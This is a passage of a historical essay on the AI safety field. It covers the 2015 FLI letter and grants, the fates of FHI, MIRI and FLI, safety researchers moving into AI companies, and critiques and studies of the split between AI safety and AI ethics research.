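MIRI and FHI had mostly worked on validity and control. The document placed these beside verification and security, which computer scientists already studied, and so presented the early groups' concerns as an extension of ordinary engineering. MIRI's corrigibility paper reached a mainstream audience the same month, at a workshop of the AAAI conference in Texas.

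The letter asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention superintelligence or extinction, which helps explain why so many researchers could sign it. So their signatures are good evidence that the subject had become respectable, but almost no evidence that they accepted Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's views about how AI was likely to go wrong.

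A few days later Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, almost six times what the field had spent in 2014. In July FLI announced the first grants, worth about $7 million, to 37 projects. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, mostly for a joint centre with Cambridge to study AI strategy and policy. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to work on aligning superintelligence. Many other recipients came from outside the early groups. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Heather Roff, a political scientist, studied how people could keep control of autonomous weapons.

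The grants gave academics a reason to work on the subject without joining MIRI or FHI, but they were temporary. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warned that many would end in 2018, along with some of the larger university grants.

Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. In 2016 Russell started a centre for human-compatible AI at Berkeley, Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI. In December 2014, a month before the Puerto Rico conference, other researchers had held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. They were concerned with harms such as biased lending and policing, and had little connection with MIRI or FHI. AI safety and AI ethics entered mainstream research in the same winter, but they had different researchers, vocabularies and funders.

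### What became of the groups

FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Its researchers spoke to the British parliament and the United Nations. In 2017 FHI started a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. The programme became FHI's largest team, and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. Researchers left and FHI could not replace them, which left much of the £13.3 million grant unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed.

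Sandberg attributes the closure to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI was used to making quick decisions, and the faculty had rigid rules. Getting one small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it, took reading and writing 308 emails, and an administrator named that amount of work "the Oxford". Sandberg lost his post in the dispute, but he also blames FHI. He admits that it put too little effort into university politics, that its messages to other parts of Oxford caused serious misunderstandings, and that it kept an informal structure after it had become too big for one. The faculty's freeze led to FHI's closure, but Sandberg's account does not establish why the faculty imposed it.

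MIRI survived but changed its purpose. In 2017 it began new lines of technical research, and from 2018 it kept most of the results private to avoid helping people build dangerous AI. At the end of 2020 it reported that this research had progressed less than it had hoped. In January 2024 it announced that it was prioritising policy and public communication. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

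The change reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to concentrate on mathematics, but it followed from Yudkowsky's long-held beliefs that an unaligned superintelligence would be fatal and that alignment would take many years. Once MIRI concluded that the research would not be ready in time, delaying the technology was the main option left.

FLI became much richer than the other groups. In 2021 Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than 60 times Musk's gift. FLI's public position also hardened. In 2015 it had asked for research on beneficial AI. In March 2023 it called for companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. FLI also looked for new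 allies. The Puerto Rico conference had been mainly for researchers, but its 2026 conference in New Orleans included faith leaders. By September 2026 more than a million people had signed its Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters included trade unionists and prominent American conservatives.

CSER and GCRI have changed less. CSER is still a research centre at Cambridge, and it continued to work closely with FHI. In 2019, for example, Shahar Avin of CSER led a session at FHI to design Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about how competition over AI might develop. GCRI has stayed small. In 2017 it was the main long-standing group besides FHI that studied AI strategy, and in 2019 Baum published a paper with Armstrong, Hanson and others on possible paths for civilisation over the very long term.

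### Careers in AI companies

Many people from these circles went on to build AI or run safety research at companies. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg had argued with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and Hassabis spoke at FHI's 2011 conference. Krakovna became a safety researcher at DeepMind. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who worked on technical safety at FHI in 2016, later led alignment teams at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Karnofsky, once the Singularity Institute's best-known critic, joined Anthropic in 2025.

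These careers gave people who took the risk seriously some influence over how companies trained and tested their models. They may also have made the danger worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and concern about safety was one of the founders' stated reasons for starting OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders could reply that others would have built powerful AI anyway, and less carefully. Nobody can test that claim directly, because there is no record of how the field would have developed without them.

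### The community as a subject of study

As these ideas became influential, social scientists began to study the people who held them. Two studies from this period used the term "epistemic community" in different ways. Belfield, who works at CSER, used it to mean a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. He applied it to AI researchers in general, and argued that their expertise and shared culture had helped them influence companies and governments. One example was an open letter on autonomous weapons that some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed.

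In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the term more narrowly and critically. They argued that effective altruism, longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority) and the study of existential risk had produced an AI safety community with its own values and ways of deciding what to believe. They examined four of its practices: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagined a computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes up a career in AI safety and gets a job building language models. At each stage, the student gets advice from people who hold the same ideas. They also pointed to funding from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who in 2022 supported many of the community's organisations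 through his FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with his exchange that November.

The early history supports much of this. LessWrong recruited people for the Singularity Institute, the institute's ideas circulated outside academic journals, and a few donors had great influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar case about the present. It argues that the field escaped some of academia's problems by building its own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

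However, the Singularity Institute's staff argued in public with Karnofsky, Goertzel, Wang and Hanson, so the community did not shut out criticism, though most of its critics were people it already knew. Most scientific fields also have their own conferences, funders and career paths. Shared habits can help explain why people in a field find a claim plausible, but they do not show that the claim is false.

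Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to this movement, went further, arguing that the drive to build AGI had its roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement and that racist and other discriminatory attitudes were still common among those pursuing it. They thought researchers should instead build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test, rather than a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres added that these ideologies were a central reason why OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to create AGI.

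Their evidence includes the movement's interest in IQ and the overlap among its donors. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) reports that the donors they name include Thiel and Tallinn. In January 2023 Bostrom, FHI's founder, apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. In it he had used a racist slur and endorsed a claim that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said that the email did not represent his views.

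The historical links, from the Extropians' mailing list to DeepMind's early investors, give some support to Torres's claim about the companies. But scientific ambition and the prospect of profit could explain much of the companies' interest in AGI without any ideology.

The claim about eugenics is weaker as an account of what the early groups proposed. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition gave everyone alive an equal starting point and the programmers no special say, which is hard to describe as a eugenic plan. The acronym also covers people who disagreed about basic questions. Hanson doubted that one AI could take over, Goertzel wanted to build AGI quickly, and MIRI now wants governments to prevent it from being built. An argument's origins also do not settle whether it is sound. If a badly aligned superintelligence would kill everyone, that would be true whatever the first people to argue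 it thought about intelligence tests. But origins can affect which harms people notice, and researchers have since tried to measure this effect.

### Measuring the divide between safety and ethics

Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for a time, had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. Aaronson then discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

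Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this division in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify safety and ethics papers, then mapped who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, whereas the figure would be about 50% if two communities of equal size paired up at random. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities.

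These figures overstate the separation between individual researchers. 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The study also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compared the topics of safety and ethics research using the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. Silva and Oduro concluded that the safety field treats racism as a lesser problem than the catastrophes it was set up to prevent.

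Part of this result comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro had a language model put each paper into one category, and they defined ethics research as the study of harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics even if its authors called it safety research, which explains why no safety paper made race central. The definitions do not fully explain why so few safety papers mentioned race at all, because a paper about tricking a model into giving harmful answers could still have reported whether the problem was worse for some groups of users.

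Some people inside the field have tried to broaden it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) describe an expansion into areas such as AI governance and the safety of whole systems, including their users, which they see as a response to the criticism. They also surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers of all kinds agreed that studies of people could provide valuable evidence about harm, but those with technical backgrounds valued such studies less and worked less often with other disciplines. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so researchers who avoid such events may differ more.

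Sandberg gives another reason for the narrow range of people at FHI. He says Oxford's insistence on conventional academic careers practically prevented the institute from hiring some people from under-represented groups. That may be true of FHI, but MIRI had no such rules and still recruited mainly from mathematics and LessWrong.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, whether the harm is a biased hiring program or a machine that escapes human control. This would remove the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety, and give ethics researchers a stronger claim to a place in discussions of safety. Researchers and funders would then compare projects by how much harm they could prevent. But the definition would not settle how to weigh present harms against a possible extinction, and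 anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument from the size of the future would still put most of the money into preventing extinction.
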